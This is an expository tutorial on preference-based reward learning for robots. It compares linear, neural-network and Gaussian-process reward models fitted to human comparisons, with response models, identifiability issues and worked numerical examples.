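# Non-parametric and parametric reward models learned from human comparisons

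## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods teach a robot what a person wants. An algorithm shows the person two behaviours of the robot, asks which is better, and repeats this with new pairs. It uses the answers to infer a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score. The robot then looks for behaviour that scores highly.

The methods differ in the shape the reward function can take. Parametric methods fix the shape in advance. For instance, they may define the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurements and learn only the weights. Non-parametric methods let the function become more complex as people answer more comparisons. The main example in robotics is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Both learn from the same kind of data and share the problems that come with it.

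### Why ask for comparisons at all

A programmer could in principle write the reward by hand. For a self-driving car, that would mean deciding how much speed, comfort and distance to other cars should count in every traffic situation the car might meet, which is rarely practical.

Demonstration is the older alternative. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person steers the robot through the task, and an algorithm infers which reward the person seems to be maximising. This works only as well as the person can steer, and a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer. People also may not want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites driving research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves, so a reward inferred from their driving would have been wrong for the car.

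People can score a behaviour without steering the car themselves, but they struggle to choose a number, such as whether a lane change is a 6 or a 7. With comparisons, they only have to pick the better of two behaviours.

Comparisons provide less information than demonstrations. A demonstration gives an action for every moment of the task, while a choice between two options yields at most one bit. Ten perfectly reliable answers can therefore identify one reward among at most 1,024 candidates, and real answers are less reliable. The person also has to experience bad behaviour in order to reject it, which matters when they are wearing the robot, as with an exoskeleton.

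### Trajectories, features and the reward

At each time step t the robot is in some state s_t and takes an action a_t. The whole sequence is a trajectory:

ξ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T)

Raw trajectories are long, so most methods first summarise each one by a short list of d numbers, its features, written Ψ(ξ). In a driving simulation that Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, used as a test, the features were distance to the other car, speed, heading angle and distance to the nearest lane centre. The reward is then a function of the features:

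R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ))

Learning the reward means learning f, the function that maps a trajectory's features to its reward. Whatever form f takes, two trajectories with identical features get identical rewards. If the person cares about jerky braking and no feature measures it, a more flexible f will not make that preference learnable.

### From rewards to answers

People are inconsistent, especially when the two options are close. Every method therefore needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for a given difference in reward. Robotics papers mostly use one of two. The probit model is

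P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ sets the amount of noise. It amounts to saying that the person perceives each reward with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ and picks whichever looks larger. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B))))

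Here β, the rationality coefficient, plays the opposite role to σ: a large β means consistent answers.

Suppose trajectory A has a reward of 3 and trajectory B has a reward of 2, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The probit model gives a probability of Φ(0.71), or about 76%, that the person answers "A", and Bradley-Terry gives about 73%. With a reward gap of 2, the figures are 92% and 88%. The models nearly agree when the rewards are close, so the choice between them is largely a matter of mathematical convenience. They differ more on large mistakes. At a gap of 5, the probability of picking the worse option is about 1 in 5,000 under probit and 1 in 150 under Bradley-Terry, so a single accidental answer has more influence on a reward fitted with the probit model.

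### What the answers cannot reveal

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory changes no answer probability, so no number of comparisons can recover that constant. Bıyık and colleagues therefore set the reward of an arbitrary point in feature space to zero, which leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. Doubling both σ and every reward leaves the ratio in the probit formula unchanged, so rewards of 3 and 2 with σ = 1 predict the same answers as rewards of 6 and 4 with σ = 2. In practice, researchers often fix σ beforehand and fit the scale of the rewards to the data. Large learned rewards may then mean that the person cares a great deal or only that they answer consistently, and it is impossible to determine which from the comparisons.

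Some noise in a person's answers helps in learning the reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize exceeds 10. A person who compares the outcomes without error will rank the prize above safety and safety above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers don't show whether to gamble. If the person sometimes errs, the error rates give information about how far apart the rewards are. Another remedy is to ask people to compare the gambles themselves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to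 a positive scale factor and an added constant.

The constant can matter when a method learns a reward for each time step and adds up the steps. If the two clips in a comparison have the same length, a constant added to every step still cancels out of the difference. But suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward for each step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead and its best plan is never to arrive, even though both rewards predict the same answers to the comparisons. Knox and colleagues found that learning in grid worlds whose episodes could end early failed catastrophically until they added a fix for this.

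### Parametric and non-parametric rewards

A parametric reward model has a fixed form and a fixed number of adjustable parameters, however much data it is trained on. For example, a weighted sum of four features has four weights whether it is trained on ten comparisons or ten thousand. A neural network of a given size is also parametric, though it has far more weights.

A non-parametric reward model can grow more complex with the number of comparisons. After N comparisons, a GP's estimate of f depends on the rewards of up to 2N trajectories, two per comparison.

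The difference matters in practice when the parametric model's assumed form is wrong. For example, a person may like a car to go at 50 km/h and dislike both 30 and 80. A reward that is linear in speed can't represent this preference, because it can only rise, fall or stay flat as speed increases. More answers won't fix this, though a designer who foresaw the problem could add distance from 50 km/h as a feature. A GP with a standard kernel can learn the peak without that feature, given enough answers about speeds near it.

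A non-parametric model still has settings to choose. A GP needs a kernel, the function that sets how strongly the rewards of two trajectories are correlated. The kernel has at least one adjustable number, the lengthscale, which controls how far apart two trajectories can be while the reward of one still helps predict the reward of the other. A poor lengthscale can spoil the fit, just as a poor feature can.

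Neural networks also blur the line between parametric and non-parametric models. In the limit of infinite width, a network with suitably scaled random weights is a Gaussian process, so theorists can analyse a very wide network as a non-parametric model even though it has a finite number of weights. The distinction is best treated as a matter of degree, based on how much of the reward's shape the designer fixes before collecting any comparisons and how much the comparisons can still change.

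### The response model remains an assumption

A flexible f relaxes the assumptions about what people want, but not those about how they answer. The GP of Bıyık and colleagues still uses the probit formula, which assumes that the person compares only R(ξ_A) and R(ξ_B).

How badly can that go wrong? The best evidence concerns comparisons between short clips of behaviour, or segments. Most work assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

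regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the robot can still collect from a given state onward. Both accounts then feed their quantity into the same logistic formula.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and again loses 1 point per step. One segment shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The first segment has zero regret. The second starts at a value of −5 and ends at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first. Most people would surely prefer the first, as the regret model predicts. They would also prefer a car that scrapes along a wall while escaping a crash to one that has lost no points yet but is speeding straight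 at a wall.

To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They scored each account by its average log loss on answers held out from fitting, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret did best, but neither account captured much of what the workers were doing. Partial return gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 54% and regret about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

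With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the partial return model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. This counts somewhat in favour of partial return, although the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help that model.

Researchers can also influence people to follow a preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained subjects to judge by either partial return or regret, and in both cases their answers moved significantly toward the model they were taught. Rewording the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also shifted answers slightly toward partial return, though with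 only nine subjects per condition. But answers from subjects trained to use partial return produced comparatively poor learned rewards when the algorithm also assumed partial return. The researchers attributed this to partial return's identifiability problems, which can prevent the algorithm from recovering the reward even when people's answers fit the model better.

None of these experiments used a GP, and the regret algorithm of Knox and colleagues learns a linear reward. The same problem should still arise with a GP, because the response model links answers to rewards in the same way whatever form f takes. A flexible model may even make the error harder to detect. It can fit the answers well, but the reward it learns for a clip then partly reflects the person's forecast of what happens after the clip ends.

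Comparisons of complete runs are safer because the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions when both trajectories begin in the same state, have deterministic transitions and run until the task is over. Many robot experiments cut trajectories off at a fixed time, though, and the models' predictions can then differ, for example when a car is about to hit something as the video stops.

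### Learning the reward or finding the best behaviour

Human comparisons can be used for reward learning or reward optimisation. In reward learning, the aim is to know R everywhere, because the robot will later have to plan in situations that the person never saw. In reward optimisation, the aim is only to find the best trajectory in a fixed setting. For example, fitting an exoskeleton involves finding a gait that is comfortable for the wearer, so there is no need to rank uncomfortable gaits accurately.

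The aims require different questions and different measures of success. Researchers usually judge reward learning by how well the model predicts answers to new comparisons between widely varied trajectories. For optimisation they use regret in a broader sense than above, meaning the true reward lost by choosing the trajectory the model ranks highest instead of the best one. A model can do badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second, because mistakes among poor trajectories don't add regret if the top one is right. Optimisation can also take fewer comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues point to earlier work with linear rewards in which an algorithm designed to find the best trajectory did so with fewer comparisons than a leading reward-learning method needed.

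For either purpose, the choice between a parametric and a non-parametric reward depends on five factors. Flexibility is the range of functions f that the model can represent. It has to be weighed against the number of comparisons needed to determine f, which matters a lot in robotics because a person has to watch two trajectories to provide each bit of information. Uncertainty matters because an algorithm that can tell where its estimate is unreliable can aim its next question there. Bıyık notes that the usual way of training a neural network gives a single best guess without showing where it is unreliable. Computation matters because the person waits while the algorithm updates the model and searches for the next pair. The last factor is dimension, the number of features d. GPs look most vulnerable here, as Bıyık and colleagues assume from the outset that d is small.

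## Linear and neural-network rewards

The simplest parametric reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w · Ψ(ξ) = w_1 Ψ_1(ξ) + … + w_d Ψ_d(ξ)

The designer chooses the d features, and the person's answers determine the d weights in w. A positive weight on speed means the person likes fast cars, and a negative weight means they dislike them.

### Learning the weights of a linear reward

Robotics researchers often learn the weights by Bayesian inference, which keeps track of how plausible every possible w is. The algorithm starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w that encodes the designer's assumptions before any answers arrive. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a prior that covers only vectors of length 1 or less, because comparisons leave the scale of the reward undetermined. After each answer, the algorithm applies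 Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) p(w)

The first term on the right is the response model, here Bradley-Terry with β = 1. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

Suppose a car's reward has two features, speed and distance to the car ahead, and only three weight vectors are possible: (1, 0) for someone who cares only about speed, (0, 1) for someone who cares only about distance, and (0.7, 0.7) for someone who cares about both equally. Each starts with a probability of 1/3. The person then compares two trajectories, A and B, where A scores 2 higher on speed and 2 lower on distance. They choose B with probability 12% if they care only about speed, 88% if they care only about distance, and 50% if they care about both equally. If they choose B, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up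 to 1, giving 8% for speed only, 59% for distance only and 33% for both. In a second comparison, A is again 2 higher on speed but only 1 lower on distance. If they choose B again, the probabilities become 2%, 78% and 20%.

In practice, there are infinitely many possible weight vectors, and the posterior has no simple formula. Bıyık and Sadigh approximate it with 1,000 samples from a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The average of the samples is the estimate of w, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

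Linear rewards need few comparisons because each answer rules out many weight vectors. If the person never makes a mistake, an answer of "A" eliminates every w that would give B the higher reward, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. If the algorithm picks pairs that split the remaining candidates in half, ten answers leave about a thousandth of them. With four features, the direction of w has only three free numbers, so ten answers can narrow each one to about a tenth of its range. Mistakes and less well-chosen pairs increase the number of answers needed, but a few dozen can still be enough. Because all trajectories share the same weights, comparing two lane changes also improves the predicted reward of an emergency stop.

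Bıyık and Sadigh needed somewhat more answers from real people. They asked ten people to answer 150 comparisons each in a driving simulation and in a task where a robot tosses a ball toward one of two baskets. The reward in each task had four features. About 70 answers were enough for the car to steer sensibly at a fixed speed, and about 100 for reasonable tosses. The algorithm chose comparisons in batches of ten because choosing them one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per comparison in simulation, compared with 4 to 6 seconds in batches. Fewer answers would probably have been enough if it had chosen each comparison using all earlier answers.

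The posterior also showed whose preferences the algorithm had learned poorly. The learned weights were more uncertain for two drivers with unusual views about collisions than for the rest. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other accepted some collisions as near misses.

### Why a linear reward cannot favour a moderate speed

Plotting every trajectory the robot can perform as a point in feature space, which together form the reachable region, helps show what a linear reward leaves out. With two features, trajectories with equal linear reward lie on a straight line perpendicular to w, and with three features they lie on a plane perpendicular to w. The reward rises steadily in the direction of w.

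Now take a point Ψ inside the region, with some room on all sides. A small step of length ε in the direction of w stays inside the region and changes the reward to

w · (Ψ + ε w/‖w‖) = w · Ψ + ε‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The new point has a higher reward, so Ψ wasn't the best. The same argument applies to every interior point, which means that the maximum must lie on the boundary unless all the weights are zero. With speed as the only feature, the boundary is just the slowest and the fastest speed, which is why a linear reward can't express a preference for 50 km/h.

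A linear reward can produce a moderate speed through a trade-off. If going faster always makes the ride rougher, a person who likes speed and dislikes roughness may do best at 50. But a car using this reward would speed up on a smoother road, which is wrong for someone who simply likes 50.

A linear reward can't represent some preferences for compromise. Suppose a robot can choose among four trajectories, with scores for speed and comfort of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). Many people would pick the last one because it is tolerable on both. But its features are a weighted average of the other three, so whatever weights the reward gives to speed and comfort, its reward is the same average of their rewards and can't exceed the highest of them.

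### Adding features by hand

A designer can get around this by adding features. With speed v and its square v² as two separate features, the reward w_1 v + w_2 v² is still linear in the weights, so the Bayesian method works as before. With weights in the ratio 100 to −1, the reward is

100v − v² = 2500 − (v − 50)²

which peaks at 50 km/h. The boundary argument still holds, but the reachable region is now the curve of points (v, v²). A curve has no interior, so every speed is on the boundary and can be the best one.

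The squared feature lets the comparisons determine where the peak is. Distance from 50 km/h needs only one weight as a feature, but it fixes the peak at 50, so the car will drive at the wrong speed for a person who prefers 60.

More general shapes need more weights. To cover every quadratic function of d features, the designer needs the d features, their d squares and all d(d − 1)/2 products of two different features, which comes to d(d + 3)/2 weights. Four features therefore need 14 weights and twenty need 230. Even then, a quadratic can have at most one peak along any feature, so it can't represent the preferences of someone who likes both 30 and 100 km/h but nothing in between.

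The designer also has to foresee what people will care about. In the tossing task, one feature measured the ball's distance to the nearest basket, but not which basket it was. Some people preferred the green basket and others the red one, and the linear reward could express this only through its weights on other features, such as how far the ball flew. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey give the example of a factory robot attaching a chair leg. The leg's angle is the obvious feature, but a robot that has never assembled a chair is unlikely to have that feature built in. They argue that users shouldn't have to design features for every new task, and use a neural network instead.

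### Rewards from a neural network

A neural reward usually scores each time step from the robot's state and action. Adding up the steps gives the reward of a segment σ:

R_θ(σ) = Σ_t r_θ(s_t, a_t)

Here r_θ is the network and θ stands for all its weights. Designers can still supply features as extra inputs, as Mehta and Losey do, so a linear reward is a special case. The response model is normally Bradley-Terry applied to the two sums. Training then looks for the θ that makes the person's actual answers as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss

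L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(chosen segment preferred to the other)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the network gives "A" a probability of 73%, an answer of "A" adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of "B" adds 1.31. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ a little in whichever direction lowers the total.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to complex simulated robots and video games. The reward networks for the robots had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights, and the researchers fitted the networks to as few as 700 human answers. A network with so many more weights than data can memorise the answers without learning anything general. To limit this, the researchers held back about a third of the answers and penalised large weights, increasing the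 penalty whenever the network did much worse on the held-back answers than on the rest.

They also modified the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better. A distracted person can press the wrong key on any question, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted chance of a wrong answer then never falls below 5%, however large the difference in reward, and a single slip distorts the reward less.

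Since this training yields no posterior, Christiano and colleagues roughly estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of three networks. They trained each network on its own random resample of the answers and used the average of the networks' rescaled outputs as the reward. When the networks disagree about which of two clips is better, the data are presumably insufficient to decide, so the algorithm asked the person about the pairs with the most disagreement.

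Choosing questions by how much the networks disagree worked unevenly. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that with three networks it did better than random choice for a four-legged walking robot but made no difference on two easier locomotion tasks. Three networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong, and later methods try to get a proper posterior from a neural reward.

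### Scoring steps or whole trajectories

Linear and neural rewards can each score either single steps or whole trajectories. A linear reward can score steps because adding up the weighted features of every step gives the same result as weighting the features' totals over the trajectory. But Bıyık and Sadigh's linear rewards score whole trajectories, while neural rewards mostly score steps because their users want to train policies.

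A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, and makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. A reward at every step makes it much easier to determine which of a trajectory's several hundred actions produced the result, though a single score at the end would be enough in principle.

A per-step reward is also easier to reuse. It applies to trajectories of any length and from any starting point, so the robot can train a new policy when the starting position or the layout of obstacles changes, without asking the person again. If the reward instead scores whole trajectories, the robot has to search for a complete trajectory in each new situation, and features such as total distance travelled may mean something different in a longer task.

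A robot can also use a per-step reward without reinforcement learning. Mehta and Losey search directly for a trajectory that maximises the summed reward, because trial and error takes time and may be unsafe when a person is touching the robot.

Some preferences don't break down into steps, however. The ball's maximum height, a feature in the tossing task, depends on the whole trajectory, as does a car's closest approach to another car. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent these features exactly unless the designer adds a running maximum or minimum to the state.

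The learned reward is reliable only in the kinds of states that the comparisons covered, which also limits its reuse. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all comparisons at the start of training, before the policy had improved. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. Continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed prevented such failures. A robot that reuses an old reward in a very different setting, without new comparisons, faces the same risk.

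### How many comparisons neural rewards need

Published experiments have mostly trained neural rewards on far fewer than tens of thousands of comparisons. Needing that many would make neural rewards impractical for most robots. People in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so 20,000 answers would take about 22 hours.

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks, including hopping, swimming and running. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers also simulated a person who always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful. On one task, human answers were more useful because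 the instructions told people to prefer robots that stood upright, and this hint proved helpful.

Seven Atari games were harder. The network had to learn from screen images, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons per game. The results matched or beat those from training on the true score in some games and fell short in others. For behaviours with no existing reward, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800, each in under an hour.

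The human experiments were single runs, so their results may be partly due to luck. The true rewards in the robot tasks were all quadratic functions of the network's inputs, as Christiano and colleagues note, so a linear reward with the inputs' squares and products as features could have represented them. The backflip is better evidence that the network's flexibility was useful.

PEBBLE reduced the number of comparisons needed by making better use of the robot's experience. Before people compare anything, the robot explores by seeking states unlike those it has already visited, so the first comparisons show varied behaviour instead of random twitching, which is hard to judge. PEBBLE also stores all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward network changes, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded old experience because its rewards were out of date.

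With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward baseline, even with up to 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also acted as human teachers and taught a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 method used 900. They needed 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. These counts are impressive, but an ordinary user may need more, because the teachers were experts who knew the algorithm and judged success by looking at the behaviour.

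Robot arms have needed more comparisons. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) followed PEBBLE's schedule for Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. The schedule has 50 comparisons every 5,000 time steps, or 5,000 over a training run of 500,000 steps. They used the same schedule to train policies in simulation for a real arm. The longest of those runs lasted a million steps, which implies 10,000 comparisons, all answered by a program.

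Learning neural-network rewards has taken hundreds to about 1,400 comparisons for simulated locomotion and up to several thousand for manipulation, with 10,000 at the top of the range, so "tens of thousands" is too high as a typical figure for robot tasks. Linear rewards with four features took far fewer, 70 to 100, but the neural networks started from raw states and had no designed features.

Counting comparisons also overstates the human effort required, because short clips are quick to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

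For reward learning, on the other hand, the counts may be too low, because the researchers measured only whether the final policy worked.

### Adding a learned correction to a hand-written reward

Designers often know something about the task even if they can't write down the full reward. For example, a robot that has to push a block should probably move its gripper toward the block. Cao and colleagues keep such a rough reward, r_0, and train a network to correct it:

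r(s, a) = r_0(s, a) + r_θ(s, a, r_0(s, a))

Training is the same as before, with the Bradley-Terry model applied to sums of the combined reward. Only the correction r_θ changes, and the model is still parametric.

The idea resembles the Bayesian prior on linear weights. Cao and colleagues derive it by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around r_0, which makes small corrections more plausible than large ones. In practice, they limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. They also rescale large hand-written rewards, which would otherwise make the correction negligible.

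The experiments used three sources for r_0: simple formulas such as the negative distance from gripper to object, code written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. On two manipulation tasks, policies trained on r_0 alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while policies trained on the combined reward, r_0 plus the correction, reached 100%. Adding a correction also worked better than training a network on demonstrations and then continuing to train it on comparisons. On the button task, continued training stalled at 20% success, while the combined reward again reached 100%.

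When Cao and colleagues cut the number of questions per session from the usual 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. The combined reward kept the success rate at 85% or more when r_0 was a simple formula or code written by GPT-5. Rewards inferred from demonstrations helped less with so few questions, because the demonstrations covered only a small part of what the robot might do.

Even a reversed formula, which rewarded moving away from the object and the goal, eventually led to 100% success. The correction network receives r_0 as an input, so it can learn that low values go with behaviour people prefer and cancel the error. This suggests that training can recover from a bad initial guess, provided r_0 is small enough to cancel and most of the answers are right. When 10% of the answers on the button task were wrong, success was 99% with a simple formula and 16% with a method without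 r_0. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46% and 2%.

The combined reward also helped on a real robot arm. Policies trained with it for 600,000 simulated steps and about 6,000 comparisons succeeded in 85% of real attempts to pick up a block and carry it to a target. PEBBLE's policies never succeeded, even after 800,000 steps and about 8,000 comparisons. On an easier pushing task, the advantage had shrunk to 95% against 90% by that point.

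There is less evidence from human answers. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons in total about opening a window in simulation, and the agent trained on the combined reward again learned faster and succeeded more often than the one trained with PEBBLE. But the volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, which would not be available when teaching a robot a task whose reward is unknown.

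## How a Gaussian process is fitted to comparisons

To fit a GP reward, the algorithm estimates the rewards of the behaviours that the person has compared, rather than a fixed list of weights as in a linear or neural reward. The kernel then extends those estimates to behaviours the person hasn't seen. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) showed how to do this from comparisons alone, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to robot trajectories. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard choice for methods that use comparisons to search for the best option.

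### From the prior to a prediction

Let x stand for the features of a behaviour. Before any answers arrive, the GP prior treats the rewards f(x_1), …, f(x_n) of any n behaviours as jointly normal, with mean zero and a covariance matrix K. The mean of zero is only a reference level. The kernel fills in the matrix, K_ij = k(x_i, x_j), and the usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x') = exp( −‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²) )

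Here ℓ is the lengthscale. The correlation between two rewards is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

The probit response model then gives each answer a probability. If the person prefers v to u, that probability is Φ(z), where z = (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ). Multiplying the prior by these probabilities gives the posterior, but the product of a normal density and several Φ terms isn't normal, so the posterior isn't a GP. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation to replace it with a GP in two steps.

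The first step finds the most probable rewards f̂ by minimising

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

where the sum runs over all answers. The first term penalises rewards that make the person's answers unlikely. The second penalises rewards that are large or that change quickly between similar behaviours. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

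The second step measures how sharply S curves around f̂ and uses a normal distribution with the same curvature. Its covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W collects the curvature from the answers. An answer about v and u adds w to the two diagonal entries of W for v and u and −w to the two entries that link them, with

w = (1 / 2σ²) [ (φ(z)/Φ(z))² + z φ(z)/Φ(z) ]

where φ is the standard normal density. The larger w is, the more the answer narrows the posterior. With √2 σ = 1, w is 0.64 if the two fitted rewards are equal and 0.01 if z = 3. An answer that was almost certain beforehand teaches the algorithm next to nothing, so it pays to choose the questions carefully.

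To predict the reward of a new behaviour x, let k_* be the list of kernel values between x and every compared behaviour. Then

mean: μ(x) = k_*ᵀ K⁻¹ f̂

variance: k(x, x) − k_*ᵀ (I + WK)⁻¹ W k_*

The mean is a sum of bumps, one centred on each compared behaviour. Winning a comparison adds to the height of a behaviour's bump, and losing one subtracts from it. The predicted probability that the person prefers r to s is

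Φ( (μ(r) − μ(s)) / √(2σ² + v) )

where v is the posterior variance of f(r) − f(s). Greater uncertainty pulls the prediction toward 50%.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose a person watches a car drive at 50 km/h (A) and at 60 km/h (B), with everything else equal, and says A is better. We measure speed in units of 10 km/h from A, so A is at 0 and B is at 1. We also set ℓ = 1 and √2 σ = 1. The correlation between the rewards of A and B is then exp(−½) ≈ 0.607.

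At the minimum of S, the push from the answer balances the prior's pull toward zero. Setting the slope to zero gives f̂ = Kβ, where β is φ(z)/Φ(z) for the winner and −φ(z)/Φ(z) for the loser. The difference between the two fitted rewards must therefore satisfy

z = 2(1 − 0.607) φ(z)/Φ(z) = 0.787 φ(z)/Φ(z)

The solution is z = 0.430, since 0.787 × 0.364/0.666 = 0.430. By symmetry, A gets a reward of 0.215 and B gets −0.215. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.546, so the predicted reward at any other speed is

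μ(x) = 0.546 [ k(x, 0) − k(x, 1) ]

At 40 km/h (x = −1), this is 0.546 × (0.607 − 0.135) = 0.257. At 20 km/h (x = −3), it is 0.546 × (0.0111 − 0.0003) = 0.006.

One noisy answer leaves most of the uncertainty in place. The standard deviation of A's reward falls only from 1 to 0.97, and that of the difference between A's and B's rewards falls from 0.89 to 0.74. If the same question were repeated, the predicted probability of the same answer would be 63%.

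### Predictions far from the comparisons

A linear reward R = wx, with a standard normal prior on the weight w, extrapolates differently. The same two steps give w = −0.51. The table compares the two fitted rewards, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Speed | GP reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.006 (1.00) | 1.52 (2.44) |
| 40 km/h | 0.257 (0.96) | 0.51 (0.81) |
| 50 km/h (A) | 0.215 (0.97) | 0 (0) |
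| 60 km/h (B) | −0.215 (0.97) | −0.51 (0.81) |
| 80 km/h | −0.068 (1.00) | −1.52 (2.44) |
| 200 km/h | 0.000 (1.00) | −7.59 (12.20) |

The linear reward keeps rising as the car slows down. The GP reward also rises a little beyond A, but it peaks at 0.31 at about 45 km/h and returns to zero at lower speeds. Under the linear reward, the probability that a slower speed beats 50 km/h is 73%, whether that speed is 49 km/h or 5. Under the GP, the probability that 20 km/h beats 50 is 44%, which is close to even.

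Returning to zero also has a drawback, because zero is higher than the reward of anything the person has rejected. The GP therefore ranks 200 km/h above 60 km/h. A cautious planner might subtract a standard deviation from each prediction, but after one answer 200 km/h still ranks higher, at −1.00 against −1.19. A designer can avoid the problem by searching only the range of speeds that the comparisons cover. The linear reward gets 200 km/h right here only because this person's dislike of speed happens to continue in a straight line.

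The contrast comes from the kernel, because a linear reward with a normal prior on its weights is also a GP, with kernel k(x, x') = x · x'. Chu and Ghahramani use that kernel for a document-ranking task with 576 features. A squared-exponential GP also approaches a linear reward if its lengthscale and the overall scale of its rewards grow together, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range.

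In return, the squared-exponential kernel can find peaks. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) simulates a person with three favourite room temperatures, one each for exercising, working and relaxing. After 19 error-free comparisons between whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, the GP's predictions did not clearly indicate whether the person preferred 18 or 20 °C. After 40, the GP gave a probability close to 1 that the person preferred 20, although they had never compared those two directly.

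### Fixing the additive constant

Comparisons leave a constant in the rewards undetermined. Chu and Ghahramani's method needs no separate step to fix it, because the prior gives higher probability to rewards near zero. This is why A and B ended up at equal distances above and below zero.

Bıyık and colleagues instead build the point whose reward they set to zero, the anchor a, into the kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−θ‖x − x'‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − a‖² − θ‖x' − a‖²)

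Here θ corresponds to 1/(2ℓ²). This is the kernel of an ordinary GP conditioned on a reward of exactly zero at the anchor a. The prior variance is therefore zero at a and rises toward 1 away from it.

The anchor doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but its position affects what the model predicts from limited data. If B is the anchor in the example, A gets 0.37, B gets 0, and a speed of 20 km/h still gets about 0. B now ties with untried speeds instead of ranking below them, and the difference between A and B shrinks from 0.43 to 0.37. An anchor far from all the data avoids both effects, because the second exponential is then close to zero. Fitting the GP without an anchor and subtracting μ(a) from every prediction afterwards also avoids them.

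### Lengthscale and noise

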